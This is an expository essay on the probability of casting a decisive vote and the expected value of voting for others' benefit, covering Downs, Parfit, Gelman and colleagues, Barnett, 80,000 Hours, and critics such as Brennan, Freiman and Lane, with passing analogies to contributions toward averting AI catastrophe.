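# The chance of casting the decisive vote, and whether the same reasoning applies to averting AI catastrophe

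## What it means for one vote to decide an election

The chance of casting the decisive vote is the probability that one person's vote changes who wins an election. It can be large on a committee of seven, but it is tiny in a national election. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) puts it at 1 in 60 million for the average American in the 2008 presidential race. Economists and political scientists became interested in this probability because they were puzzled about why people vote at all. Some authors have since argued that even a chance this small can make a vote worth casting, because the result affects millions of people. Arguments that one person should give work or money to preventing a catastrophe caused by AI systems also rely on multiplying a small chance by very large stakes. Both arguments need a clear account of what it means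 for one contribution to decide a collective outcome, and researchers have developed that account most fully for elections.

### Making and breaking ties

Suppose a voter prefers X in an election between X and Y, where the candidate with more votes wins and a coin toss settles a tie. If the number of other voters is even, they may split in half, and her vote then breaks the tie. If the number is odd, X may be one vote behind, and her vote then creates a tie. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, calls a vote decisive in either case. In all other cases, her vote does not affect who wins.

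A decisive vote is worth less than the name suggests. Suppose the voter breaks a tie in favour of X. Had she stayed at home, X would still have had an even chance on the coin toss, so her vote raised X's chance of winning from 50 to 100 percent. That is half an election. Had she been about to vote for Y instead, X would have lost for certain, and her change of mind is worth a whole election. These are X's chances of winning in each of the close cases:

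| Result among the other voters | She abstains | She votes for X | She votes for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tie | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| X one vote behind | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| X one vote ahead | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With an odd number of other voters, switching from Y to X gains at most half an election. It gains that half in two situations, when X is one vote behind and when X is one vote ahead. Ord points out in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that the expected effect is therefore about the same as with an even number. Gelman and Katz (2001) use these values in their measure of voting power in *How much does a vote count?*, where a vote counts 0 if it changes nothing, ½ if it makes or breaks a tie, and 1 if it settles the winner alone.

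Published estimates for the same election can differ by a factor of two without conflicting, because they may assume different alternatives for the voter. In *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) consider a person who will either vote for one candidate or not vote. They note that someone wavering between the two parties has a higher chance of being decisive.

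### Why anyone votes

The economist Anthony Downs made the small chance of casting the decisive vote a problem for theories of democracy. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, Downs (1957) set out a model in which each citizen compares the benefits she expects from government under each party and votes for the party that offers more. He called the gap in expected benefits the party differential. However wide the gap is, a single vote does little to secure it. Downs described the individual's vote as "lost in a sea of other votes" in a passage from the book that the blogger DBx (2017) reprints. He also concluded that citizens have little reason to inform themselves before voting, since they get the benefits of a well-informed electorate whether or not they are informed themselves.

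The usual way to write the problem down is

R = pB − C

Here R is the net reward of voting, B is the benefit to the voter of having her preferred candidate win instead of the other, p is the probability that her vote brings this about, and C is the cost of voting, including the trip to the polling station, the queue, and the time spent deciding. She votes if R is above zero. Sanders, in *On the Costs, Utilities and Simple Joys of Voting*, credits the equation to Downs, though Riker and Ordeshook (1968) did much to popularize it in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*. As Owen and Grofman make explicit in *To vote or not to vote*, p compares voting with staying at home, so it has to include the half from the coin toss.

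A voter who counts only her own gains has little reason to vote. In *Voting as a Rational Choice*, Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007) consider an election with a million voters in which each candidate is expected to get between 47 and 53 percent of the vote. If the outcome is worth $10,000 to one voter, her expected gain from voting is less than 10 cents. Voting almost always costs more than that, yet millions of people vote.

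Riker and Ordeshook responded to the conclusion, common in the theory of the time, that voting is irrational because it "usually costs more to vote than one can expect to get in return". They added a term, D, for the satisfaction of doing one's duty as a citizen, which the voter receives whoever wins. With D included, voting can be rational at any value of p. But the theory may then become empty, since a large enough D can account for any act. In a retrospective note under the same title, *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006), one of the two recalled that duty had never been the main point. They had wanted to show that people respond sensibly to how competitive an election is, that is, to p.

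Another solution keeps the formula but counts other people's gains in B as well as the voter's own, which the algebra allows. Downs remarked that the model "leaves room for altruism", because people may benefit from doing good to others. If B can include the result's benefits to everybody, it may be very large, and then the exact size of p matters.

### From a forecast to a probability

Before the election nobody knows the final vote shares, but a forecaster can say which are likely and which are not. Picture this as a curve over all the shares X might receive, from 0 to 100 percent, high over the likely ones and low over the unlikely ones, with a total area of 1 beneath it. A vote is decisive if the other voters land on 50 percent, or within a vote of it. With n voters the possible shares lie 1/n apart, so the chance of landing on any one of them is the area of a strip 1/n wide: the height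 of the curve at that point, divided by n. Writing f for the height of the curve,

chance of a decisive vote ≈ f(0.5) / n

Gelman, King and Boscardin use this approximation and find that it works for both even and odd numbers of voters, as long as n is reasonably large.

Suppose a million other people vote, and X's share of their votes is equally likely to be anything between 45 and 55 percent. The curve is then a flat block one tenth of the scale wide, so its height must be 10 for its area to be 1. Dividing 10 by a million gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of a tie. Counting gives the same answer, because X's total may be any whole number from 450,000 to 550,000, and only one of these roughly 100,000 equally likely results is a tie. Compared with abstaining, the vote raises X's chance of winning by half of that, or 1 in 200,000. Edlin and colleagues get this smaller figure directly from the same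 forecast because they use the margin between the candidates, which runs from −10 to +10 points here and so spreads the curve over twice the width.

A flat block is a crude forecast, but a more realistic curve need not change the result much. Edlin and colleagues mention a bell curve centred on a four-point lead for X, with a standard deviation of three points. In terms of vote share, it peaks at 52 percent, and its height at 50 percent is about 11. X is now a clear favourite, but the chance of a decisive vote in an electorate of a million is still about 1 in 91,000. The chance is much lower when the curve is close to zero at 50 percent, as in a safe seat where the forecast runs from 65 to 75 percent.

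The curve describes what somebody knows before election day, so the chance of casting the decisive vote depends on that person's information as well as on the election, and a voter with better polls may rightly arrive at a different number from her neighbour's. If the forecast is as uncertain for a large electorate as for a small one, the height of the curve stays the same and the chance is inversely proportional to n, the number of voters. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, found this to be roughly true of elections in the United States and Europe, where swings of opinion move many voters together. The coin-toss model, in which every voter independently picks a candidate with the same fixed probability, leaves out such swings and gives very different answers.

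The formula covers an election decided by a single count. For one vote to decide an American presidential election, the voter's state must be tied without her, and the state's electoral votes must then be enough to settle the national result. Gelman, King and Boscardin multiply the probability of a tie in the state by the probability that its electoral votes are decisive given that tie. The condition matters because a tie in a strongly Republican state like Utah would probably mean that the Democrat had already won comfortably elsewhere.

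### The one-in-n baseline

When an election is decided by one vote, every voter on the winning side is decisive, and in most elections nobody is. A 1/n chance for each of n voters is therefore not strictly like holding one ticket in a lottery with a single winner, although that comparison gives it intuitive appeal. Ord has a better reason for using 1/n as a baseline. The total benefit of electing the better candidate grows with the number of people the election affects, while the chance of being decisive shrinks with the number of voters, and at 1/n the two effects cancel. A vote's expected benefit to everybody is then about equal to the average benefit to one citizen, whatever the size of the electorate. For example, if a good result is worth an average of $100 to each of a million citizens, it is worth $100 million in total, and a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the election is worth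 $100.

The figure is approximate because it leaves out two adjustments. When voting is compared with abstaining, the coin toss halves the figure to $50. The second adjustment raises it, because elections also affect children and other people who do not vote. If only a third of the population turns out, the total benefit is three times what a count of voters would suggest. Neither adjustment grows with the size of the electorate. The chance of 1 in 100,000 in the example above is ten times the baseline, which is a useful benchmark for other estimates. If the chance is well above the baseline, a vote can have a large expected benefit for others, but at a millionth of the baseline the expected benefit is almost zero.

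### Recounts and courts

When the margin in a real election is a few hundred votes, officials recount, lawyers challenge ballots and judges rule on them, so it can seem that no single vote settles the result. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, for example, no voter could point to a moment when her own ballot tipped the result. A reader's comment under Gelman's blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) gives the figures. The first count put Al Franken 215 votes behind Norm Coleman, out of some 2.8 million, which triggered a mandatory recount. After the state's canvassing board had gone through the challenged ballots and counted 953 absentee ballots that officials had wrongly rejected, Franken led by 225. Further scrutiny in April raised his lead to 312.

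Gelman, Katz and Bafumi answer this objection in an appendix. They replace the sharp line at 50 percent with a grey zone. Below the zone X certainly loses, above it X certainly wins, and inside it X's chance of winning rises with X's share of the vote. Inside the zone, one more vote for X slightly raises that chance by making X a little more likely to secure a recount, win one or avoid one. The effect of each vote is small, but the zone is far wider than a single exact tie, so the election is correspondingly more likely to land in it.

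The example with a million voters shows how the two effects cancel. Suppose any result within 500 votes of the halfway mark goes to court, and X's chance of winning there rises evenly from 0 at the bottom of that range to 1 at the top. The range covers about 1,000 of the 100,000 possible totals, so the election has a 1 in 100 chance of going to court. If it does, moving one vote from Y to X adds 1 in 1,000 to X's chance. The product is 1 in 100,000, as before. Adding a vote for X instead of switching one moves X's share half as far and so has half the effect, as with the coin toss. The rise doesn't have to be even. If a legal threshold for recounts makes some votes count for more than others, the increases still add up to 1, the difference between certain defeat and certain victory.

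The calculation requires the grey zone to be narrow compared with the uncertainty of the forecast, so that the curve is nearly level across it. Gelman and colleagues suggest a zone of half a percentage point on either side of the middle, against a forecast accurate to about two points. This condition is easy to meet. In Minnesota, the margin shifted by 527 votes between the first count and the last, less than 0.02% of the total. The reply also assumes that more votes make victory likelier. If corrupt officials had fixed the winner beforehand, extra votes would not raise X's chance of winning.

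### Pascal's mugging and baseline risk

Multiplying tiny chances by enormous stakes can lead to absurd results. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue. In Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for a wallet whose contents are worth one happy day, and promises to return with 1,000 quadrillion happy days, produced by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. He can therefore expect 100 happy days in exchange for one, so he hands over the wallet. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that every quantity in the story is finite, unlike the infinite reward in heaven in Pascal's wager. A Pascal's mugging is any case in which a promise of enormous value at a minute probability seems to oblige a person who maximises expected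 value to accept the offer.

Whether a case fits that description depends on which probability is minute. It could be the baseline risk, which is the probability that a disaster happens at all, or the difference one person makes, which is the probability that her action prevents it. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a variant set in a pub, replaces the mugger's magic with plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, and the minute probability is the chance that one everyday action affects that future. The two probabilities also differ in elections. In the example with a million voters, the worse candidate may have an even chance of winning, while the chance that one more vote keeps that candidate out is 1 in 200,000.

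## The case for voting to benefit others

A person who cares how an election affects other people can have a good reason to vote even when her own expected gain is a few cents. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) made this point in a letter to *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, replying to two essays according to which an act utilitarian should ignore very tiny chances. An act utilitarian chooses the act with the greatest expected benefit to everyone, minus its costs. If she ignored tiny chances, she would have no reason to vote or to contribute to many other public goods. Parfit took his reply from the political philosopher Brian Barry, who had published it in 1965. Parfit (1984) repeated it in *Reasons and Persons*, in a chapter on five "mistakes in moral mathematics".

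### Superior and Inferior

Parfit imagines an American presidential election between two candidates called Superior and Inferior. Some Americans, a rich minority, would do better under Inferior, but everyone else's gains under Superior outweigh their losses. A voter in a large state that could go either way has a chance of about 1 in 100 million of changing the result, a figure Parfit took from Riker and Ordeshook. The United States had about 200 million people at the time. Leaving out effects on foreigners, the expected benefit of voting for Superior is

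(average net benefit per American × 200 million) / 100 million − the costs of voting

The two large numbers reduce to a factor of 2, so the vote is worth casting if Superior's victory would benefit the average American by more than half the cost of voting. If the trip to the polls costs $10 in time and trouble, the average benefit has to be more than $5, and Parfit thought one would have to be "pretty cynical" to doubt that it was. If 1 in 100 million is instead the chance of making or breaking a tie, the coin toss that settles a tie halves the expected benefit, and the threshold rises to $10, which is still low.

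The calculation works because the odds against deciding the election and the number of people affected happen to be of similar size. Parfit did not show that this holds for other electorates.

### Why the size of the electorate drops out

Edlin and colleagues supplied the general argument. They start from the usual equation, R = pB − C, and split the benefit B into a selfish part and a social part:

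B = B_self + α × N × B_soc

B_self is what the voter herself gains if her candidate wins. N is the number of people the election affects, and B_soc is their average gain, as she judges it. α is the weight she gives to a dollar for a stranger compared with a dollar for herself. It is zero for a purely selfish voter, and Edlin and colleagues expect it to be below 1 for most people.

They then write p as K/n, where n is the number of voters and K measures how competitive the race is. Multiplying p by B gives

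pB = K × B_self / n + α × K × (N/n) × B_soc

The selfish term has n in its denominator and nothing in its numerator that grows with n, so it shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. The social term depends on n only through the ratio N/n, the number of people affected per voter. That ratio is about the same in a town as in a country, so the social term stays roughly constant.

In their dollar example, each candidate expects between 47 and 53 percent of the vote, so K is about 8.3, and a third of the population votes, so N/n is 3. If the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, one vote is worth 8.3 × 3 × $10, or about $250, to other people. A voter with α = 0.1 values that at $25, so she should vote if voting costs her less than that. The table below keeps these assumptions, gives the voter a personal stake of $10,000 and varies only the size of the place. The last row treats the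 country as holding a single popular vote, without the Electoral College.

| Population | Voters | Chance that her vote changes the winner | Selfish term | Social term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 1 in 400 | $25 | $25 |
| 300,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 83 cents | $25 |
| 3 million | 1 million | 1 in 120,000 | 8 cents | $25 |
| 300 million | 100 million | 1 in 12 million | under a tenth of a cent | $25 |

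The same calculation can help a person decide how to vote. A shareholder in a company with four owners may sensibly vote for her own interest. In a national election, the expected personal benefit of a vote is close to zero, so even a mostly selfish person who has a reason to vote should choose the candidate she thinks is better for the country.

The social-benefit argument requires p to be of the order of 1/n. Edlin and colleagues note that the political scientist Keith Dowding dismissed the argument because he believed p could be as low as 10⁻⁹⁰. No plausible benefit would make up for a probability that small.

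### Rationality and selfishness

Gelman (2009), in *“Rationality” does not imply “self-interested”*, defines rational behaviour as "reasonable, purposeful behavior", whoever benefits from it. On this view, a vote is like a lottery ticket whose prize goes to the whole population. Economists often use a narrower definition, calling a choice rational only if it serves the interests of the person making it. Gelman was replying to the writer Conor Clarke, who had called people who vote to make a difference less rational than someone who never leaves the house for fear of meteors. Gelman objected that Clarke had added "individual benefit" to the meaning of "rational".

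One might object that this, like Riker and Ordeshook's duty term, could explain any act. Edlin and colleagues answer that a sense of duty is worth the same to the voter however close the race is, but they multiply the social benefit by the chance of being decisive and by the number of people affected. If they are right, voters should respond to how close the race is and how much is at stake, which researchers can test.

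The weight α is harder to estimate. In *Why vote?*, Gelman (2005) supposes a benefit of $100 to each American, $30 billion in all, and divides it by 100 because people care less about others than about themselves. At a 1 in 10 million chance of casting the decisive vote, the remaining $300 million is still worth $30 to the voter. A reader named Bill Carone pointed out in the comments that somebody who applied α = 0.1 to the whole world would rather give a penny to each of six billion people than receive a million dollars herself. Gelman accepted the arithmetic. Anyone who would take the million has an α below 1/60, and at 1/60 the $250 in the earlier example is worth only about $4 to her. Carone concluded that voting is inconsistent with how people make their other decisions. Gelman answered that nobody is consistent across the whole of life, and that people can still reason well within one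 part of it, as a chess player does without first asking whether to play chess at all.

That reply may not satisfy someone who wants a single standard for all her choices. But a low α shows only that many people would not think the effort worthwhile. It doesn't reduce the $250 that others can expect to gain, and Parfit's voter, who counts everyone equally, has an α of 1.

### What happens when everyone reasons this way

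The chance of deciding an election depends on how many other people vote, and they may all be making the same calculation. Edlin and colleagues find that this stabilizes turnout. When fewer people vote, n falls and the chance of casting the decisive vote, K/n, rises, so voting becomes worthwhile for some who would have stayed at home. Higher turnout has the opposite effect, and those who find voting most burdensome stop voting. Turnout settles where the share of citizens who find voting worthwhile equals the share who vote.

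Suppose that a third of the population is eligible and K is 10, the values Edlin and colleagues use for a fairly close election. With a benefit of $10 per person and α = 0.1, a vote is worth $30 to the voter if everyone eligible turns out, $60 at 50 percent turnout and $120 at 25 percent. Suppose also that citizens' costs of voting are spread evenly from $0 to $120. Turnout then settles at 50 percent, because a vote is worth $60 at that turnout and half the citizens have costs below $60.

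If the benefit fell to $2.50 per person, a vote at 50 percent turnout would be worth only $15, and just one citizen in eight would vote. But each person who drops out makes the remaining votes more valuable, so turnout stops falling at 25 percent, where a vote is worth $30 and a quarter of citizens have costs below that.

Edlin and colleagues assumed that the burden of voting varies from person to person and that some people like voting enough to do it whatever the stakes. In their calculation, turnout stayed between 20 and 80 percent as the importance of the election varied a hundredfold. Selfish voters face the same feedback, but their expected gains are so small that turnout in a large election would settle below 1 percent.

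In the feedback, a reader compared voting to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Gelman replied that voting is different because staying at home is not always the best choice. If hardly anyone else votes, a single vote is quite likely to decide the election.

Some of what voters do and say fits the theory. Turnout in the United States is highest in presidential elections and lowest in local ones, and it tends to be higher when people expect a close race. Supporters of a third candidate in British constituencies often switch to one of the two leaders, which makes sense if they want to affect the result. In the 2001 British Election Study, 66 percent of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for groups people care about, such as pensioners and the disabled. Only 25 percent thought it was a good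 way to get benefits for themselves and their families.

Edlin and colleagues concede that other theories could explain the same facts. For example, campaigns and newspapers put more effort into close races, and that alone could raise turnout. Experiments can separate the two explanations, but their results so far conflict. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed people polls indicating either a close or a one-sided race. The polls changed what people believed about the race but not whether they voted, and a much larger trial during the 2014 elections for governor also found little effect on turnout. Biggers, Hendry and Huber, in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, got the opposite result.

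If closeness leaves turnout unchanged, the feedback is a poor description of real voters. The case for voting still holds, because it depends on a vote's expected effect and not on why other people vote. In the Science News article *Counting how votes count*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina said that people vote for the satisfaction of it, and that those who vote to affect the outcome are deluding themselves. Edlin answered in the same article that, whatever people's motives are, it is reasonable to vote in the hope of affecting the result.

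### Barnett's two conditions

Barnett asks only whether a public-spirited citizen should vote, and leaves aside why people do. His voter gives everyone's interests equal weight, her own included. Let N be the number of citizens, b the average benefit to each of electing the better candidate, c the cost of voting, and d the chance that her vote makes or breaks a tie. Voting is then rational if two conditions hold:

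- the stakes condition, b > 2c: the average benefit per citizen is more than twice the cost of voting;
- the chances condition, d ≥ 1/N: the chance of casting the decisive vote is at least one divided by the number of citizens.

Electing the better candidate is worth b × N in total, and a decisive vote secures half of that because of the coin toss. The expected benefit of voting is therefore ½ × b × N × d. By the chances condition, N × d is at least 1, so the expected benefit is at least ½b. By the stakes condition, ½b is greater than c, so the expected benefit is greater than the cost.

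Meeting both conditions is sufficient, but a voter can fall short on one if she exceeds the other by enough. The average benefit must exceed a fifth of the cost of voting if her chance is ten times 1/N, and twenty times the cost if her chance is a tenth of 1/N. Barnett argues separately that the chances condition holds whenever the underdog has at least a 10 percent chance of winning.

He uses public spending to assess the stakes condition. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost the United States an estimated $1.4 trillion to $3.5 trillion, which is more than $4,000 per citizen even at the low end. When he wrote, the federal government raised over $3 trillion a year in taxes, or about $10,000 per citizen. If one candidate would spend that money 5 percent more efficiently than the other, the difference would be worth $500 to each citizen. The Congressional Budget Office projects federal revenue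 of $5.6 trillion in 2026, or about $16,000 per person, which would raise the value of the same 5 percent difference to about $800.

The war figure measures the cost of the wars, not the difference between two candidates. If electing one of them cut the chance of a war on that scale by 5 percentage points, the expected saving would be around $200 per citizen. That would still justify a trip to the polls costing up to $100. Barnett assumes the 5 percent gain in efficiency, and he grants that the real difference is sometimes close to zero. Two candidates may have similar platforms, or one may help rural voters about as much as the other helps urban ones.

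He also compares voting only with staying at home. A public-spirited person might have a better use for the hour.

### Federal spending and the value of a vote

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good with their careers, makes that wider comparison in *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* It expected the federal government to spend $17.5 trillion over the four years after the 2020 election, about $53,000 per American. A voter in a swing state might have a 1 in 10 million chance of changing who wins. Multiplying that chance by the total spending gives $1.75 million, the amount she can expect to influence. The Congressional Budget Office projects federal spending of $7.4 trillion for 2026 alone, and four years at that rate would raise the amount she can expect to influence to nearly $3 million.

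Her vote can affect only part of this $1.75 million, because most of the budget would be the same under either president. In the article's example, one party would spend 0.5 percent of national income on foreign aid and the other 0.3 percent. A vote for the first party with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election would then move an expected $17,800 into aid, about 1 percent of the $1.75 million.

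Even the $17,800 is only the amount of money moved. That money would otherwise have gone to something else, such as roads or lower taxes, so only the difference in value counts. If a dollar of aid does as much good as $1.50 used the other way, the vote does about $8,900 worth of good. If it does as much good as 50 cents, the vote does about $8,900 worth of harm.

Published estimates of the value of a single vote vary mainly because their authors assume different benefits per person. Science News reports a value of $3,000, based on a benefit of $100 to each of 300 million Americans and a 1 in 10 million chance of casting the decisive vote. *Vote for Charity's Sake* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2008) says that voting in a battleground state such as Colorado or New Mexico may be equivalent to giving others $30,000 to $50,000. At the same chance, that would require a benefit of $1,000 to $1,700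 per person. Applying Barnett's 5 percent to $1.75 million of influenced spending gives $87,500. These authors all chose a benefit that seemed modest given what governments do, and none of them measured it.

Some of what governments do hardly shows up in a budget. 80,000 Hours supposes that the chance of nuclear war over four years is 1 in 1,000 under one president and 1 in 500 under the other. If such a war would kill 80 percent of Americans, and each would pay $1 million to avoid dying in it, a swing-state vote for the safer candidate is worth about $25,000 for the reduced risk of nuclear war alone.

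80,000 Hours then compares voting with giving to charity. A vote worth $100,000 does as much good as a gift of $1,000 to a charity that turns each dollar into $100 worth of benefit. If voting takes an hour, a donor would have to earn and give away $1,000 in that time to match it. Voting is therefore an excellent use of an hour for somebody who already follows politics. For somebody who doesn't, deciding how to vote might take a week's work, making the time required 10 to 100 times greater. 80,000 Hours thinks that such a person may do more good by spending that time on a high-impact job. It also discounts the value of a vote for the chance of backing the worse candidate. A voter who is 75 percent sure which candidate is better can expect to do half as much good as one who is certain.

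### Safe states

The case is much weaker where the result is not in doubt, as Gelman acknowledges. In his 2009 post, he puts the chance of a decisive vote in New York, California and Texas at closer to 1 in a billion. In *Yes, it is rational to vote*, Gelman (2007) tells readers in Utah, Wyoming and Massachusetts that a presidential vote may not be worth their time, though the same ballot often includes closer local races.

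In *Go Vote!*, a blogger writing as Brian (2008) thought that this left too many Americans without a reason to vote. He agreed that rational voting requires some altruism, but focused on how a vote affects later elections. When a party does badly, its supporters lose heart, and fewer of them vote or campaign the next time. People across the country notice the national vote total, so a vote in New York might encourage like-minded voters in a swing state four years later. Brian suspected that each vote now produces more than one future vote, but he did not calculate the number. A reader replied that a vote may also motivate the other side's supporters, and that the two effects could nearly cancel out.

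## The case against voting for its effect

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Christopher Freiman think voting is a poor way to help others, even in a swing state. Brennan used to base this view partly on how small the chance of casting the decisive vote is, and an example in his book *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) implies odds worse than 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. But in *The Probability of Being Decisive and the Ethics of Voting* (2020), he agreed with Barnett that the model behind such figures gives far too low a chance. He added that if good votes matter more than he had thought, so do bad ones. If a vote in New Mexico can be worth $50,000 to other people, a vote for the wrong candidate can cost them as much.

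*Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism* (Brennan and Freiman, 2023) addresses effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money and often recommend voting in close races. Its main point, which Lane (2025) endorses in *Expert Disagreement and the Duty to Vote*, is that the issues dividing candidates are too complex for most voters to form a justified belief about who would do better. Once the effort of trying to form one is included, voting generally isn't worth it. In other work, Brennan and Freiman both argue that the same time could do more good elsewhere.

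### Backing the worse candidate

Let V be the expected benefit to others of a vote for the better candidate. A vote for the worse candidate then does expected harm of the same size. If a voter has probability q of picking the better one, her vote is worth

q × V − (1 − q) × V = (2q − 1) × V

Being only 75 percent confident of having picked the better candidate therefore halves the expected value of a vote. At 60 percent the vote keeps a fifth of its value, and at 50 percent it is worth nothing. Below 50 percent it does harm on average. The same reduction applies to any attempt to help that could backfire, including work on AI safety.

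A small edge over chance can still be enough to justify voting. If V is $250 and the trip to the polls costs $10, the voter needs to be right just over 52 percent of the time. If V is $30,000, she needs to be right about 50.02 percent of the time. So the critics have to show that her judgment is close to worthless, not just poor.

Brennan thinks most voters' judgment is that bad. In *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA*, he writes that people usually support a party because of arbitrary historical ties that have little to do with anyone's interests. Close results seem to support him. If the electorate splits evenly and one candidate is better for the public, half the voters have chosen the worse one, so the vote of a voter picked at random has an expected value of zero. To expect her vote to do good, a voter needs some reason to think she chooses better than a random voter.

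Brennan also objects that opposing votes cancel. If voting for a Democrat is like giving $5,000 to charity, he asks, isn't voting for a Republican like stealing $5,000? This is a good objection to urging everyone to vote, because in a close race that may add as many bad votes as good ones. It doesn't apply to one person's decision to vote, because her opponents will vote whether or not she does.

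80,000 Hours replies that a voter has to defer to other voters only if they are as well informed, honest and motivated as she is. Many are not. Before the 2014 election, only 38 percent of Americans knew that Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. In another survey, a third thought the government spent more on foreign aid than on Social Security, although aid took about 1 percent of the budget and Social Security 17 percent. Others vote out of habit or loyalty, or for whoever will benefit their own family. Someone who looks up the candidates' positions and what experts think of them, and who cares about everybody affected, has an advantage over these voters.

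80,000 Hours adds that if everyone deferred to everyone else, nobody would bother to become informed. That is a reason to encourage people to study politics, but it doesn't make any particular voter more likely to be right.

A voter who is usually right can still do harm if her vote cancels or outweighs the votes of people who know more. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1996) showed that a less informed voter with no party attachment may prefer to abstain even when voting takes no effort or money. Suppose there are only two eligible voters, a coin toss settles a tie, and both voters want whichever candidate is better for the public. One knows who that is, and the other is right 60 percent of the time. If the less informed voter stays at home, the better candidate is certain to win. If she votes, there is a 40 percent chance that she backs the worse candidate and forces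 a coin toss, so the better candidate's chance of winning falls to 80 percent.

Her vote matters only when she disagrees with somebody who knows more. So q in the formula should be her chance of being right when the race is close enough for her vote to count, which may be lower than her usual chance. This problem is less serious in a national election, where many of the people who would decide without her know no more than she does or want something different.

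The reply from 80,000 Hours works for voters who have some evidence that their judgment is good, such as a record of accurate political forecasts or professional knowledge of a major campaign issue. Feeling well informed is not enough, because research cited by Lane shows that people tend to rate themselves above average and to see others as more biased than themselves.

The formula can also understate the value of voting. 80,000 Hours points out that the better candidate is easiest to identify when the difference between candidates is large, which is when a good vote is worth most. For example, a voter might be 90 percent likely to be right in an election where V is $10,000, and be guessing in another where V is $1,000. Her two votes would be worth $8,000 out of a possible $11,000, or 73 percent. Using her average q of 70 percent in the formula gives only 40 percent.

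Brennan has compared voting to buying a lottery ticket without knowing the prize or the odds. In *Political Beliefs, Uncertainty, and the Expected Value of Paralysis* (2020), the philosopher Richard Chappell answers that a voter needs only good reason to think that one candidate is better overall and that the race may be close. A president's unforeseen effects might be good or bad, but they cancel out in the voter's estimate unless she has a particular reason to expect them to favour one side.

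A reader named Doug offered such a reason, arguing that American politics tends to swing back, so electing Barack Obama may have made Donald Trump's election more likely. Chappell found this more troubling than Brennan's argument, but replied that many reforms, such as popular social services, outlast the governments that introduce them, and that there is little reason to expect every gain to provoke an equal loss. A partial backlash reduces V, but the vote does harm only if the backlash outweighs the original gain.

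### What it takes to vote well

Lane sees a tension in the usual case for voting. Going to the polls takes little effort, and voting does a lot of good if the voter picks the right candidate, but working out which candidate is right may take much more effort.

Barnett largely sets this problem aside. He asks whether voting is rational given the beliefs a citizen ought to have, so he assumes his voter is well informed, and he grants that his view may be compatible with that of critics who stress voters' ignorance. This assumption protects his conclusion but limits it to people who have already informed themselves. Lane objects that, for anyone else, the stakes condition should include the effort of becoming informed.

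By Barnett's own figures, a voter can justify doing some reading before she votes. If the benefit is $500 per citizen and the chance of a decisive vote is at the one-in-n baseline, a vote is worth $250, or $125 if the voter is 75 percent likely to be right. If her time is worth $25 an hour, she can justify spending up to five hours on learning and voting together. If the chance is ten times the baseline, she can justify up to fifty hours.

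Freiman estimates the cost over a lifetime in his book *Why It's OK to Ignore Politics* (2020). Someone who spends an hour a month on politics from age 20 to 60 could instead work those hours at the average American wage of $22.50 and invest the money at 8 percent. She would end up with about $70,000, enough to save 17 lives at $4,000 each. Most of that is interest. The wages alone add up to $10,800, which would save fewer than three lives, and the price of saving a life may rise while the money grows. The 480 hours also cover ten presidential elections at 48 hours each, just within the fifty-hour limit, and the same knowledge helps with the other races on the ballot. 80,000 Hours notes that the case for voting is about twice as strong when two important races are close.

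The value of studying depends on how much it improves the voter's judgment. If V is $30,000, raising q from 60 to 75 percent adds $9,000 to the value of her vote, but if V is $250, it adds only $75. Freiman doubts that knowledge helps much, since informed people are good at defending their own side. In an experiment he cites, Kahan and colleagues (2017) found that people who were good with numbers interpreted data less accurately when it went against their politics. They still did better than people who were bad with numbers, which suggests that knowledge can improve judgment without removing bias.

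80,000 Hours suggests that people with little time ask a bright friend who shares their values and follows politics, or look at which candidate the rest of the world prefers. Asking a friend takes minutes, but people often choose friends who share their politics, so the friend may have the same blind spots.

Lane goes further than Brennan and Freiman, arguing that on some questions no amount of study is enough. In 2015, a panel of 43 economists considered whether gradually raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour by 2020 would substantially reduce employment among low-wage workers. Twenty-six percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and 38 percent were uncertain. A year later, voters in Washington State voted on whether to raise their minimum wage from $9.47 to $13.50. Lane thinks lay people should suspend judgment when experts are this divided. Since they then cannot vote on the basis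 of justified beliefs, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, they have no duty to vote on that basis.

One might answer that a voter needs only a probability that jobs will be lost. Lane replies that the voter also needs beliefs about what the job losses would lead to, and experts may disagree about that too. Splitting the possibilities more finely only creates more points of disagreement.

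This seems too demanding. People choose jobs and medical treatments by putting a rough value on outcomes whose further effects they can't trace. Lane also accepts that if experts agree on nine important issues out of ten and one candidate sides with them, citizens plausibly have a duty to vote for that candidate. The argument therefore applies most strongly to referendums on a single disputed policy and to primaries, where the candidates often agree on the issues experts have settled.

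### Better uses of the time

An informed vote may still do less good than something else the voter could do. In *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, Freiman imagines a driver on her way to the polls who sees a baseball hit a child in the eye. If she takes the child to the hospital, she will save the child's sight but miss the vote, and clearly she should do so. Freiman thinks voters face the same choice at every election. They could work a few hours of overtime and give the $50 they earn to the Seva Foundation, an eye-care charity. He says $50 is enough to prevent one person from going blind.

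Freiman calls the vote inconsequential, but his argument doesn't require it to be. He can accept that voting has positive expected value and still hold that the $50 does more good.

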